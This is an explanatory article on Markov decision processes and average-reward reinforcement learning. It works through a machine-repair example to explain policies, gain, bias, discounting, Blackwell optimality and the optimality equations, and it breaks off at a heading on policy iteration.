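# Markov decision processes and average reward: how agents decide under uncertainty, and what their logs show

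## Markov decision processes: the parts and a worked example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world whose responses are partly random. At each step the agent observes the state of the world and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the previous state and the action. The model came out of operations research, the study of how best to run factories, inventories, fleets and the like, in the 1950s. Economists, ecologists and health planners now use it too, and it is the usual model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

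The agent can be a person or a piece of software. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) uses "decision maker" to mean a "possibly animate entity", which covers both a shopkeeper and the software that reorders the shopkeeper's stock.

### The parts of the model

In this example, a machine is either Good or Worn. A Good machine runs and earns 10 per step, with a 0.2 chance each step of becoming Worn. When the machine is Worn, the agent can either keep running it, which earns 6 per step and leaves it Worn, or spend one step on a repair that costs 8 and makes it Good again.

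| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | run | 10 | Good with probability 0.8, Worn with probability 0.2 |
| Worn | run | 6 | Worn |
| Worn | repair | −8 | Good |

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines an MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, and a probability distribution over the starting state. That table gives everything except the starting distribution, so specifying that the machine starts in the Good state completes the MDP.

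The states must be mutually exclusive, and each must contain all the relevant information. By "relevant", Puterman and Chan mean that the state and the chosen action fully specify the rewards and the probabilities of what follows. The available actions may differ between states; in this example, repair is not an option when the machine is Good.

A transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. It covers only the net change over the step, so if a belt slips and an operator tightens it again within the step, the model leaves out both events.

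Rewards are single numbers, and costs are negative rewards. Sometimes the reward depends on the next state as well as on the current state and action. In that case, one can use the expected reward to compute averages. In a two-state example by Puterman and Chan, an action gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2, so its expected reward is 3. Grand-Clément points out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which policies are best. For example, adding 8 to each of the machine's rewards makes them 18, 14 and 0 but does not change the decision about repairs.

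### The Markov property

The word "Markov" stands for one assumption: given the present state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to a forecast of the next state. In symbols,

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Whether the Markov property holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* trace the idea to classical mechanics, where a body's position and momentum, together with the forces on it, are enough to predict its motion without knowing its past. The state has to include momentum because position alone is not enough to predict the motion.

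Suppose a puck slides without friction along a row of numbered squares, moving one square per step, and the state records only which square it is on. A puck on square 5 will move to 6 if it came from 4, and to 4 if it came from 6. Predicting the next square requires knowing the previous square as well as the current one, so the Markov property fails. Adding the direction of travel to the state restores the property but about doubles the number of states. Most failures of the property can be fixed by adding information to the state in this way, though doing so often makes the model much bigger.

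The wearing machine has the Markov property by assumption. Its chance of wearing is 0.2 on the first run after a repair and still 0.2 on the fiftieth. Real machines age, so for many of them "Good" would be as inadequate a description of the state as "square 5".

### Where the model came from

*A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) grew out of an equipment replacement problem, and its last section describes an ageing machine like this one, with several possible sources of failure. The chance that a given source causes a breakdown or a defective item depends on how many items the machine has made. The state therefore records, for each source, how many items the machine has made since the operator last inspected that source. At each stage the operator can produce, inspect, repair or replace, and wants the lowest expected cost per item.

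Puterman and Chan credit Bellman with naming the model and list some forerunners, including Wald on statistical decisions, Massé on reservoir management and Shapley on games with random moves. The other founding text is a book by Howard (1960), which works through examples such as taxicab operation, baseball and car replacement. Howard's work began with a different problem, which was commercially secret at the time. Howard (2002) recalls that the retailer Sears, Roebuck wanted to know which customers should get its catalogues. The model had about 50 states, with a transition each season, and the reward was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues mailed. The best policy differed from Sears's existing policy. It also differed from the policy with the highest immediate return, because a mailing affects the customer's later state. The model predicted that profitability would rise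 by a few percent, worth several million dollars a year, and the results after Sears adopted the policy were close to the prediction. A solution method came out of this work, and Howard says he did not know of Bellman's ideas on it, though his adviser may have.

The catalogue problem also shows how much the model assumes about its agent. The agent sees the current state before it acts, and one number per step captures everything it cares about. The second assumption is strong when the outcomes are unlike one another. Puterman and Chan give the example of a player in a fantasy game who wins a sword, a shield and a vial of potion. The player must put a value on each item and be indifferent between any two hauls with the same total value.

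The usual version also makes the agent risk neutral, so it values a certain 100 dollars and an even chance of 200 or nothing equally. Many sensible agents are not risk neutral. For example, a football coach near the end of a game may want to gamble when behind but avoid risk when ahead. The model can be changed to include other attitudes to risk, but the best policy for one attitude may not be best for another.

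The model describes an agent only by what it does in each situation and assumes nothing about how it thinks. A lookup table, a neural network and an experienced foreman count as the same agent if they act alike.

### Policies

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. That is the everyday sense. Grand-Clément's most general definition lets the rule use the whole history of states and actions so far, and the narrower classes arise by restricting what the rule may look at. The machine is small enough to show them all:

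- "Always repair a Worn machine" and "never repair" are stationary deterministic policies. They give the same action every time the same state comes up.
- "When the machine is Worn, flip a fair coin" is a stationary random policy.
- "Repair a Worn machine on even-numbered steps only" uses the clock as well as the state. Textbooks call such a policy Markovian, since it ignores the past, but it is not stationary.
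- "Repair a Worn machine once it has run at least three times since the last repair" is history-dependent. Somebody has to keep count.

The more general policies have practical drawbacks. Puterman and Chan note that the storage a history-dependent policy needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Random policies can be hard to explain to the people who use them, such as doctors. In Grand-Clément's hospital example, the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments, so a random policy chooses treatments partly with a random-number generator.

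The agent rarely needs to randomise or remember the past. Puterman and Chan argue that randomising doesn't help because the expected reward of a random choice is a weighted average of the actions' expected rewards, so it cannot exceed that of the best action. They also report that in finite models with an unlimited horizon, under several of the usual objectives, some stationary deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy, including those that use the whole history. This leaves only the stationary deterministic policies to search, though there can still be many. The machine has two, while a model with 50 states, the size of Howard's, and two actions in each would have 2⁵⁰, about a million billion.

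The Markov property restricts how the world responds to the agent's actions, but not how the agent chooses them. Under the rule that counts to three, a Worn machine that has run once since its last repair will certainly be Worn at the next step, and one that has run three times will certainly be Good. An observer who sees only the sequence of states (Good, Good, Worn, Good and so on) would find that earlier states help to predict the next one even when the current state is known. The observer might wrongly conclude that the machine has some hidden condition, when in fact the agent is keeping a count. If the observer adds the count to the state, the same rule becomes stationary and earlier states no longer improve the prediction.

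### What happens under a fixed policy

Once the agent settles on a stationary policy, it has no decisions left to make, and the states form a Markov chain. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Finite-State Markov Chains* defines a Markov chain as a process whose next value depends on the past only through the most recent value, with probabilities that stay the same over time. The probability of moving from s to s′ is the probability of choosing each action in s times the probability that this action leads to s′, summed over the actions.

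Under "always repair", a Good machine stays Good with probability 0.8 and a Worn one becomes Good for certain. If the machine starts Good, the chance that it is Good after one, two and three steps is 0.8, 0.84 and 0.832. The numbers are closing in on a limit. The limit is the stationary distribution, the distribution over states that a further step of the chain leaves unchanged. Write g for the probability of Good and w for the probability of Worn. A machine is Good now either because it was Good and did not wear or because it was Worn and the agent repaired it, so

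g = 0.8g + w, with g + w = 1.

The first equation gives w = 0.2g, and hence g = 5/6 and w = 1/6. In the long run the machine spends five steps in six running and one in six under repair. The average reward per step, which the literature calls the gain of the policy, is

(5/6) × 10 + (1/6) × (−8) = 7.

We can check this by averaging the reward over one repair cycle. A Good machine lasts five steps on average before it wears, since 1/0.2 = 5, so an average cycle has five runs and one repair. The total reward over those six steps is 50 − 8 = 42, which is 42/6 = 7 per step.

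Under "never repair", a Good machine eventually wears and then stays Worn forever. The stationary distribution therefore puts probability 1 on Worn, and the average reward is 6. The machine earns 10 per step while it is Good, but this lasts only about five steps, so it doesn't affect the average over an unlimited run.

A state is recurrent if the process is certain to keep returning to it, and transient if the process eventually leaves it for good. Both states are recurrent under "always repair", but Good is transient under "never repair" while Worn is still recurrent. Whether a state is transient can depend on the policy as well as on the machine, and one agent may spend most of its time in a state that another agent leaves and never revisits.

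Bellman proved in 1957 that the best total return over N steps grows like N times a constant, the long-run rate, which is the same for every starting state. For the machine, that constant is 7. The proof requires that every state can follow every other in a single step, whatever the decision. The machine does not meet this condition, because a repair never leaves it Worn. Bellman remarked that one could relax the condition considerably, so long as the states form one interlinked system rather than two separate ones.

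The same arithmetic, with longer cycles, gives the averages for the remaining rules.

| What the agent does with a Worn machine | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| always repairs it | 7.00 |
| repairs it on even-numbered steps only | 6.93 |
| repairs it once it has run three times since the last repair | 6.91 |
| flips a fair coin | 6.86 |
| never repairs it | 6.00 |

An agent that looked only at the next reward would choose the policy in the bottom row, because a repair earns 14 less than a run in that step. Sears would have made the same mistake if it had judged each mailing by its immediate return.

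### Ten lines of a log

Here is an invented log of the machine, the sort of record an operator might keep.

| Step | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | run | 10 |
| 2 | Good | run | 10 |
| 3 | Good | run | 10 |
| 4 | Worn | repair | −8 |
| 5 | Good | run | 10 |
| 6 | Good | run | 10 |
| 7 | Worn | run | 6 |
| 8 | Worn | repair | −8 |
| 9 | Good | run | 10 |
| 10 | Good | run | 10 |

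If the log entries are correct, the machine became Worn twice, and the agent repaired it twice and ran it once while it was Worn. The rewards add up to 60, or 6 per step.

The total does not show whether the agent acted well. The average of 6 does not mean the repairs were pointless, even though a machine that is never repaired earns the same average in the long run. Ten steps are few, and this machine wore somewhat faster than usual. Judging an action requires the model and an objective. If the machine will work indefinitely and the objective is the long-run average, running it at step 7 lost 1, because putting off the repair by one step added a step worth 6 to a stream that averages 7. If the owner scraps the machine after step 10, running it at step 7 was right and repairing it at step 8 was the error. The last three steps brought in 12, even with no further wear, while three Worn runs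 would have brought in 18. The table does not show which case applies.

It is even harder to tell why the agent chose as it did. The state is the same at steps 7 and 8 but the actions differ, which rules out every stationary deterministic policy if the log shows everything the agent saw. The coin-flipper could still have produced these lines by chance, and the agent that repairs on even-numbered steps and the one that counts to three could have produced them without any luck in their choices. The long-run averages of these three agents lie within 0.08 of one another, so telling them apart from rewards alone would take a long record. A longer record of the actions would help more, since the first repair on an odd-numbered step would eliminate the even-step rule. Even after identifying the agent's rule, the observer would still not know what the agent was trying to achieve by following it.

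An agent can also face three kinds of uncertainty. First, outcomes are random, so an agent that knows the state and every probability still cannot tell whether the next run will wear the machine. Second, states may be hidden. An agent without a gauge might see only the items coming off the line and have to guess whether the machine is Good or Worn. Third, the model may be unknown, so that the agent sees the state but doesn't know that the chance of wear is 0.2. An agent that had only these ten lines would count six runs of a Good machine whose next state is known, two of which ended in Worn, and would estimate the chance of wear at one in three. At that rate "always repair" would average 5.5 per step, less than the 6 from never repairing, so the agent would stop repairing a machine that it should repair.

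## Choosing what the agent should maximise: discounted or average reward

A repair earns 14 less than a run in the step when it happens. But a Good machine earns 4 more per step than a Worn one and lasts five steps on average, so the repair brings in an average of 20 extra over the steps that follow. Whether 20 later is worth 14 now depends on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. The table of rewards and probabilities doesn't specify that weight, so the modeller has to choose an objective.

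### Discounted value

The most popular objective in reinforcement learning gives less weight to a reward the later it arrives. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. The discounted value of a policy π from a state s is the expected weighted total:

v(π, s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s].

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the value stays finite even if the run never ends. With γ = 0.9 they add up to 10, and a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

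A Worn machine that the agent never repairs is worth 6/(1 − γ). Under "always repair", the values of the two states depend on each other:

v(Good) = 10 + γ[0.8 v(Good) + 0.2 v(Worn)]
v(Worn) = −8 + γ v(Good).

Solving these gives the value of a Worn machine under each policy.

| Discount factor | Never repair | Always repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 57.3 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 127.4 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 687.5 |

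The better policy changes between γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.95. A single repair reduces the reward by 14 now, then adds 4 on the next step, 4 with probability 0.8 on the step after that, and so on. The expected discounted gain is 4γ/(1 − 0.8γ), which equals 14 when γ = 35/38, or about 0.921. The agent faces the same choice each time the machine is Worn, so it should never repair if γ is below this value and always repair if γ is above it.

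In some problems, the discount factor is set by the circumstances. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) mentions the time value of money, where (1 − γ)/γ is the interest rate per step, and the risk that something outside the agent's control ends the process. If the process has a fixed chance 1 − γ of ending after each step, the expected undiscounted total reward up to the end equals the discounted value. So the owner of the machine should stop repairing it if interest is above 3/35, about 8.6% per step, or if the plant has more than a 3/38 chance, about 7.9%, of closing after each step. A single discount factor is a poor model of closure when the risk depends on what the agent does, for instance if Worn machines cause accidents that shut the plant.

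### Gain and bias

An owner who pays no interest and expects no closure has no obvious reason to pick 0.90 rather than 0.95, yet that choice determines whether the machine ever gets a repair. The gain, which is 7 under "always repair" and 6 under "never repair", avoids the choice. In symbols,

g(π, s) = lim (1/T) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} | start in s] as T grows.

The bias is the total extra reward, relative to the gain, that a policy collects because it starts in a given state:

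h(π, s) = lim E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + … + (r_{T−1} − g) | start in s].

(If the chain cycles with a fixed period, this sum can keep oscillating, and we use its long-run average instead.) Under "always repair", an agent that starts with a Worn machine earns −8 in the first step, which is 15 below the average of 7, and is then in the same position as an agent that started with a Good machine. The two biases therefore differ by 15, which is called the span. They also average to zero over the stationary distribution, so they are 2.5 for Good and −12.5 for Worn. Under "never repair", they are 20 for Good and 0 for Worn.

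Blackwell showed in 1962 how the three quantities fit together. As γ approaches 1,

v(π, s) = g(π, s)/(1 − γ) + h(π, s) + an error that shrinks to zero.

For a Worn machine under "always repair" at γ = 0.95, the formula gives 140 − 12.5 = 127.5, and the exact value is 127.4. The threshold also follows from this formula. Repairing earns 1 more per step in the long run but starts 12.5 behind, so it is better once 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 12.5, which happens at γ of roughly 0.92.

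### What the gain leaves out

Suppose the machine first has to be installed. From a new state, Start, the agent can take either of two one-step routes to a Good machine, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 3. After that it always repairs. Both routes have a gain of 7, because a single reward doesn't change the average over an unlimited run, so maximising gain alone gives no reason to prefer the second route. The bias is −4.5 for the first route and −1.5 for the second, and the difference is the extra reward of 3.

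The gains would still tie if the payment were 3 million. In *Bias Optimality*, Lewis and Puterman call the gain "underselective" for this reason. They describe a warehouse manager who could follow any ordering policy for any finite time, then switch to one with the best average, and still achieve that average. Likewise, an agent has a gain of 7 even if it leaves the machine Worn for its first million steps and only then starts repairing it.

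Gain can fail to separate policies even when every state is recurrent under every policy, although Dewanto and Gallagher say it is selective enough in that case because there is no early phase to overlook. Suppose the owner forbids running a Worn machine, which makes both states recurrent, and adds a fast setting on which a Good machine earns 13 per step but wears with probability 0.4. An average cycle on the fast setting is 2.5 runs and one repair, which earns 32.5 − 8 = 24.5 in 3.5 steps, or 7 per step, the same gain as the normal setting. But its bias is about 1.8 higher in both states, and its discounted value is higher at every discount factor, because the money comes in sooner. Lewis and Puterman describe the bias as capturing an "implicit discounting" on recurrent states, which is why it favours the fast setting here.

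### From gain-optimal to Blackwell-optimal

A gain-optimal policy has the largest gain from every state. A bias-optimal policy has the largest bias among the gain-optimal ones. Two policies can still tie on both measures. For example, suppose the agent has two routes from Start that each take two steps. One gives rewards of 3 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 3. The gains and biases are equal, but any agent that discounts prefers the first route.

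Veinott (1969), whose work Dewanto and Gallagher summarise, arranged these criteria in a ladder. A policy π* is n-discount-optimal if, for every other policy π and every state s,

lim [v(π*, s) − v(π, s)] / (1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1.

With n = −1, the difference is multiplied by 1 − γ, which leaves only the gains, so a policy that meets the condition is gain-optimal. With n = 0, it is bias-optimal. With n = 1, the condition separates the two-step routes, because their values differ by 3 − 3γ and dividing by 1 − γ leaves 3. A policy that meets the condition for one n also meets it for every smaller n, and Veinott showed that from some finite n onward only the Blackwell-optimal policies meet it.

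A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. It isn't obvious that one exists, since the best policy might keep changing as γ rises. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the argument that rules this out:

1. The discounted value of a stationary policy solves a set of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
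2. The difference between the values of two policies is therefore also such a ratio. It is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors.
3. A finite model has finitely many stationary deterministic policies and states, so one can take the largest of all these crossing points. Above it no two policies ever change places, and whichever is best there stays best all the way to 1.

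For a Worn machine, the difference in value between repairing and not repairing is (15.2γ − 14)/[(1 − γ)(1 + 0.2γ)], which is positive only when γ exceeds 35/38. "Always repair" is therefore optimal for every discount factor above 35/38, which makes it Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal.

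### How close to 1 is close enough

Finding 35/38 required solving for both policies. Nobody can solve for all 2⁵⁰ policies in a model with 50 states, so a modeller would like a safe discount factor that depends only on the size of the model. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived one that holds for every finite MDP whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. In *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) tightened this bound and extended it to two-player games in which only one player acts in each state. They credit 2009 work on such games with the first bound of this type.

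Their result uses the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which falls to 0 as γ rises to 1. For a model with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal when

ρ < 1 / [4 W Mⁿ⁻¹ C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down.

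The proof shows that the threshold is always a root of some polynomial in ρ with whole-number coefficients. If no coefficient is larger than H in absolute value, then by a classical result of Cauchy no positive root is smaller than 1/(2H). The paper keeps H small by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. For the machine, the polynomial is 70ρ − 6, whose root 3/35 is the threshold found above. The values n = 2, W = 10 and M = 5 alone are enough to show that the coefficients are at most 300, so ρ < 1/600 is safe, which means γ > 600/601. According to the comparison by Allamigeon and colleagues, the 2023 method would have allowed coefficients up to 400,000 for a model of this size.

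The guarantee is very cautious. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) roughly measures how many steps ahead the agent looks, and the bound requires 601 when about 13 would be enough. With ten states, rewards up to 10 and probabilities in hundredths, the required horizon grows to about 2 × 10²² steps. Double-precision arithmetic would round the corresponding discount factor to 1.

A better proof could not shrink such numbers much, because some models require numbers about that large. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which the agent can either stay still for zero reward or accept a negative reward to attempt a climb of n − 1 stages. Each stage succeeds with probability 1/M, failure sends the agent back to the bottom, and the top gives a reward of 1 per step for ever. Climbing is the better choice in the long run because the agent eventually reaches the top. But with the same ten states, rewards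 and probabilities, an agent will choose to climb only if it looks about 10¹⁹ steps ahead.

The bound on the horizon is much lower when nothing is random and the modeller wants only the best gain. For that case, the paper cites Zwick and Paterson's 1996 bound of 8Wn³ steps, where n is the number of states and W is the largest reward. With ten states and rewards up to 10, the bound is 80,000 steps.

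### The dispute over discounting

These thresholds are the main practical argument against discounting, because the agent's designer usually doesn't know the transition probabilities and so can't compute the threshold. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives another example, in which an agent choosing between a printer loop and a mail loop picks the worse one whenever γ is below about 0.803. It also cites a proof by Schwartz that no discount factor, however high, is safe for every problem.

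A high discount factor has a drawback too, because it makes the values of different actions hard to tell apart. At γ = 0.999, a Worn machine has a value of about 6,987 if the agent repairs it now, and only about 1 less if the agent runs it once more and repairs it next time. An agent whose value estimates are off by even a tenth of a percent can't tell which is better. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for long horizons in general in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*.

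In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make a more fundamental objection. It concerns agents that use function approximation in continuing tasks, which never end or reset. These agents store their policy in a limited set of parameters, such as neural network weights, because a table of every state would be too large.

The usual definition of a discount-optimal policy requires it to have the highest value in every state. Such a policy exists when the agent can represent every policy, but may not exist otherwise. Suppose a factory alternates between an old machine and a new one, using each for a long time, and repairs are worthwhile only on the new one. If the agent's compressed policy has to treat all Worn machines alike, then "always repair" has the higher value while the new machine is in use, and "never repair" has the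 higher value while the old one is. Neither is better in every state, so the definition can't be used to choose between them.

Policies can be ranked by averaging their values over states, but one has to choose the weights. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by how often the policy visits it, and show that the discount factor then doesn't affect the ranking, because the weighted average of discounted values, multiplied by 1 − γ, equals the gain for every γ. For the machine at γ = 0.9, "always repair" has a value of 72.5 in the Good state and 57.3 in the Worn state. Under this policy the machine is Good five-sixths of the time and Worn one-sixth, so the weighted average is 70, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 7. "Never repair" has a weighted average of 60, which gives 6. Repairing therefore wins by this measure, even though an agent that compares actions state by state at γ = 0.9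 chooses not to repair. The state-by-state comparison starts from a Worn machine, while the weighted average also accounts for how rarely the machine is Worn if the agent always repairs it.

One could instead weight states by their probability of being the starting state, rather than by how often the agent visits them. This gives every policy a single number and makes discounting a valid optimisation problem. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this option but reject it because a long-lived agent may never see its starting state again. That is a reasonable view of what such an agent should care about, but it doesn't show a mathematical defect, so the title of their paper overstates their argument. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses this same objective and defends it as "arguably more natural" when the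 aim is to end a period of learning with one good policy.

Average reward also needs a condition before it can rank every policy. If a policy can end up in either of two separate groups of states, its gain depends on where it starts, and two policies can again each be better from a different start. The best achievable gain is the same from every state if the MDP is weakly communicating, meaning that, apart from states that are transient under every policy, each state can be reached from every other under some policy. The machine is weakly communicating, even with Start added.

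Discounting needs no such conditions. We can update a guess at the values of the states by replacing each state's value with the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the expected guessed value of the next state. If we update two different guesses this way, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. This shrinking is called contraction, and the standard solution methods rely on it because it makes repeated updates converge to the same values from any starting guess. Without discounting, two guesses that differ by 5 in every state still differ by 5 after the update.

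Gain can also jump when the policy barely changes, as Grand-Clément and Petrik point out. Suppose a machine earns nothing until the agent switches it on, and 1 per step for ever afterwards. An agent that flips the switch with a probability of one in a million per step has a gain of 1, and an agent that never flips it has a gain of 0. Such jumps are awkward for methods that improve a policy by small adjustments. The discounted value falls smoothly to 0 as the probability of flipping the switch does.

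Finally, getting the reward early may be the whole point. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, train language models that write out their reasoning before answering a question. Each token, a word or part of a word, is a step, and a correct final answer earns 1. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful attempts take L steps on average, its discounted value for γ near 1 is about

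p[1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest successful attempts. With a lower discount factor, the agent can favour a shorter attempt over a more reliable one. If a gamble with success probability p reaches the answer one step sooner than a sure method, the agent prefers the gamble whenever γ is below p. Ayoub and colleagues report much shorter reasoning on several mathematics benchmarks with no loss of accuracy. They also prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists within any finite set of allowed policies, but only for tasks of limited length, so the proof doesn't resolve the problem Naik and colleagues raise about continuing tasks.

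For a task with no end and no natural discount rate, average reward seems to state the goal better, with bias to break ties. For a task with a beginning that matters, or with an actual interest rate or risk of ending, discounting describes the problem more accurately. Many people who use a discount factor have neither kind of task and choose one because their algorithm needs it. They should at least check whether the best policy changes when they raise it.

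### When a reward can express the goal

To use either objective, someone must first turn the goal into rewards. The reward hypothesis is the belief that this can always be done. Whether it holds depends on what counts as a goal and what the reward can be based on.

A reward can always express the goal of following one particular stationary deterministic policy, by giving 1 for the action that policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. Now suppose an owner wants two machines serviced with the same brand of oil, but doesn't mind whether it is brand A or brand B. The acceptable policies are "A for both" and "B for both". No reward that depends only on which machine is due for service and which oil the agent uses can make these two policies optimal without making the mixed ones optimal too. If "A for both" is optimal, then A is a best action for the first machine, and if "B for both"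 is optimal, then B is a best action for the second. Any policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal, so using A for the first machine and B for the second would also be optimal.

The same reasoning gives a general test for discounted reward. A set of acceptable stationary deterministic policies can be exactly the set that is optimal from every state only if the acceptable actions in each state don't depend on what the agent does in other states. When they do, adding memory to the state can help. For example, if the state also records the last brand used, the owner can give a reward of 1 for every service that matches it.

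Kazemi and colleagues automate this for a large family of goals called omega-regular. These are conditions on an entire infinite sequence of events, such as "from some point on, the machine is never Worn for two steps in a row". A small automaton reads the events as they happen, tracks what matters for the goal, and gives the agent rewards. The agent then works in a larger MDP whose states combine the state of the world with that of the automaton, so the reward again depends only on the current state and action.

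Kazemi and colleagues' translation to average reward covers goals that no finite stretch of bad behaviour can ruin. Average reward ignores the early steps, which suits these goals, although it was a fault when the agent had to choose between routes with rewards of 0 and 3. The translation doesn't cover "Never let the machine overheat", because a single overheating violates that goal permanently but doesn't affect the long-run average. The method also needs an MDP in which the agent can recover from its mistakes. Attaching an automaton carelessly can destroy that property by adding memory states that the agent can never leave, so Kazemi and colleagues build their automata to avoid this. For an owner who puts satisfying the condition first and reward second, they find the policy with the highest average reward among those most likely to satisfy the condition.

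## Computing the best policy when the model is known

Comparing the gains of all the policies is practical only for models as small as the machine. For larger models, the usual methods work state by state, using an equation that links the gain to the bias, which is the extra reward from starting in one state rather than another.

### The optimality equation

Let V_N(s) be the largest expected total reward over N steps from state s. The first step earns r(s, a) and leaves N − 1 steps, so

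V_N(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{N−1}(s′)].

Suppose the best gain g is the same from every state. Over a long run the total is then roughly Ng plus a correction h(s) for the starting state. Putting Ng + h(s) on the left and (N − 1)g + h(s′) on the right, then cancelling, leaves the average-reward optimality equation:

g + h(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)].

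The gain plus the bias of a state equals the best sum of immediate reward and expected next bias. For the machine, with h(Good) set to 0, the two equations are

g = 10 + 0.2 h(Worn)
g + h(Worn) = max[6 + h(Worn), −8].

The solution is g = 7 and h(Worn) = −15. With these values, the first line gives 10 − 3 = 7. In the second line, running gives −9 and repairing gives −8. The larger value is −8, which equals 7 − 15.

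A solution to the equation proves that no policy does better. The right-hand side is a maximum over actions, so the expected reward of any action in state s is at most g + h(s) minus the expected h of the next state. When we add these bounds over T steps, the intermediate h terms cancel. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) uses this to show that no agent, even one with a memory, can expect a total reward of more than Tg plus the span of the bias. For the machine, this bound is 7T + 15, so no long-run average can exceed 7.

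The equation determines h only up to a constant. Adding 100 to h in every state raises both sides by 100, because the probabilities of the next states sum to 1. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020) note in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* that n states give n equations for n + 1 unknowns. The usual remedy is to set h to 0 in one reference state. Here that gives 0 and −15, which work as well as the true biases of 2.5 and −12.5.

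The missing constant sometimes matters. On the fast setting, a Good machine earns 13 and wears with probability 0.4, so it scores 13 − 6 = 7. The normal setting scores 10 − 3 = 7, so the two tie in the equation. The fast setting's bias is about 1.8 higher in both states, but the equation doesn't distinguish policies whose biases differ by the same amount in every state. Choosing between gain-optimal policies by their bias requires another equation.

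### Which states can reach which

Whether the best gain is the same from every state depends on which states the agent can reach. In one example, an agent can work at site A for 5 per step or at site B for 4, and moving either way takes a step that earns nothing. In another, the owner of a Worn machine can also sell it for 50 and then rent out the floor space for 3 per step forever.

| Class of MDP | Condition | Example |
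|---|---|---|
| Unichain | Under every stationary deterministic policy, the recurrent states form a single group | The machine |
| Communicating | Each state can be reached from every other under some policy | The machine, the two sites |
| Weakly communicating | As above, apart from states that are transient under every policy | The machine with Start added |
| Multichain | None of the above | The machine that can be sold |

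The two sites are communicating but not unichain, because "stay where you are" has two separate recurrent groups. Every unichain MDP is weakly communicating.

Papers define "multichain" differently. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs*, apply it to every MDP, so a theorem about multichain MDPs covers all MDPs. *On reachability of Markov chains* (2018) applies it whenever some stationary policy has two or more recurrent groups, which would include the two sites. The table follows Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017), who use it in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* only for models that are not weakly communicating.

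In a weakly communicating model the agent can always recover from a mistake. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, argue that real systems often lack this property, and give the example of a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb back up. They also note that h may not be unique, even up to a constant. If both sites gave a reward of 5, the optimality equation would hold for any h whose values at A and B differ by at most 5, since moving would never score higher than staying.

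### The second equation

When the best gain depends on the state, the agent has to steer towards a good region as well as act well once there. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, call the steering part the navigation subproblem. Each part gets an equation:

g(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)
g(s) + h(s) = max over the actions that attain the first maximum of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)].

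The machine that can be sold has a best gain of 7 from Good and Worn and 3 from Sold. The first equation rules out selling because it would lower the gain from 7 to 3, so the second equation compares only running and repairing. If the second equation also included selling, with h(Sold) set to 0, selling would score 50 against −8 for repairing, and the agent would give up 4 per step forever for a single payment.

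When the gain is the same in every state, every action attains the maximum in the first equation. That equation then has no effect, and the second becomes the ordinary optimality equation.

Restricting the second maximum is awkward in calculations, so many papers take it over all actions. Zurek and Chen warn that the modified pair can have false solutions. In the sale example, one such solution is g = 9 for Good and Worn and 3 for Sold, with h equal to 5, 0 and −41. Both modified equations hold in every state, yet no policy earns 9 per step. In the Worn state, running and repairing both attain the first maximum, but only selling attains the second. A solution can be trusted if a single policy attains both maxima in every state. Zurek and Chen prove that such a policy exists exactly when the solution also satisfies the original, restricted pair.

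### Policy iteration

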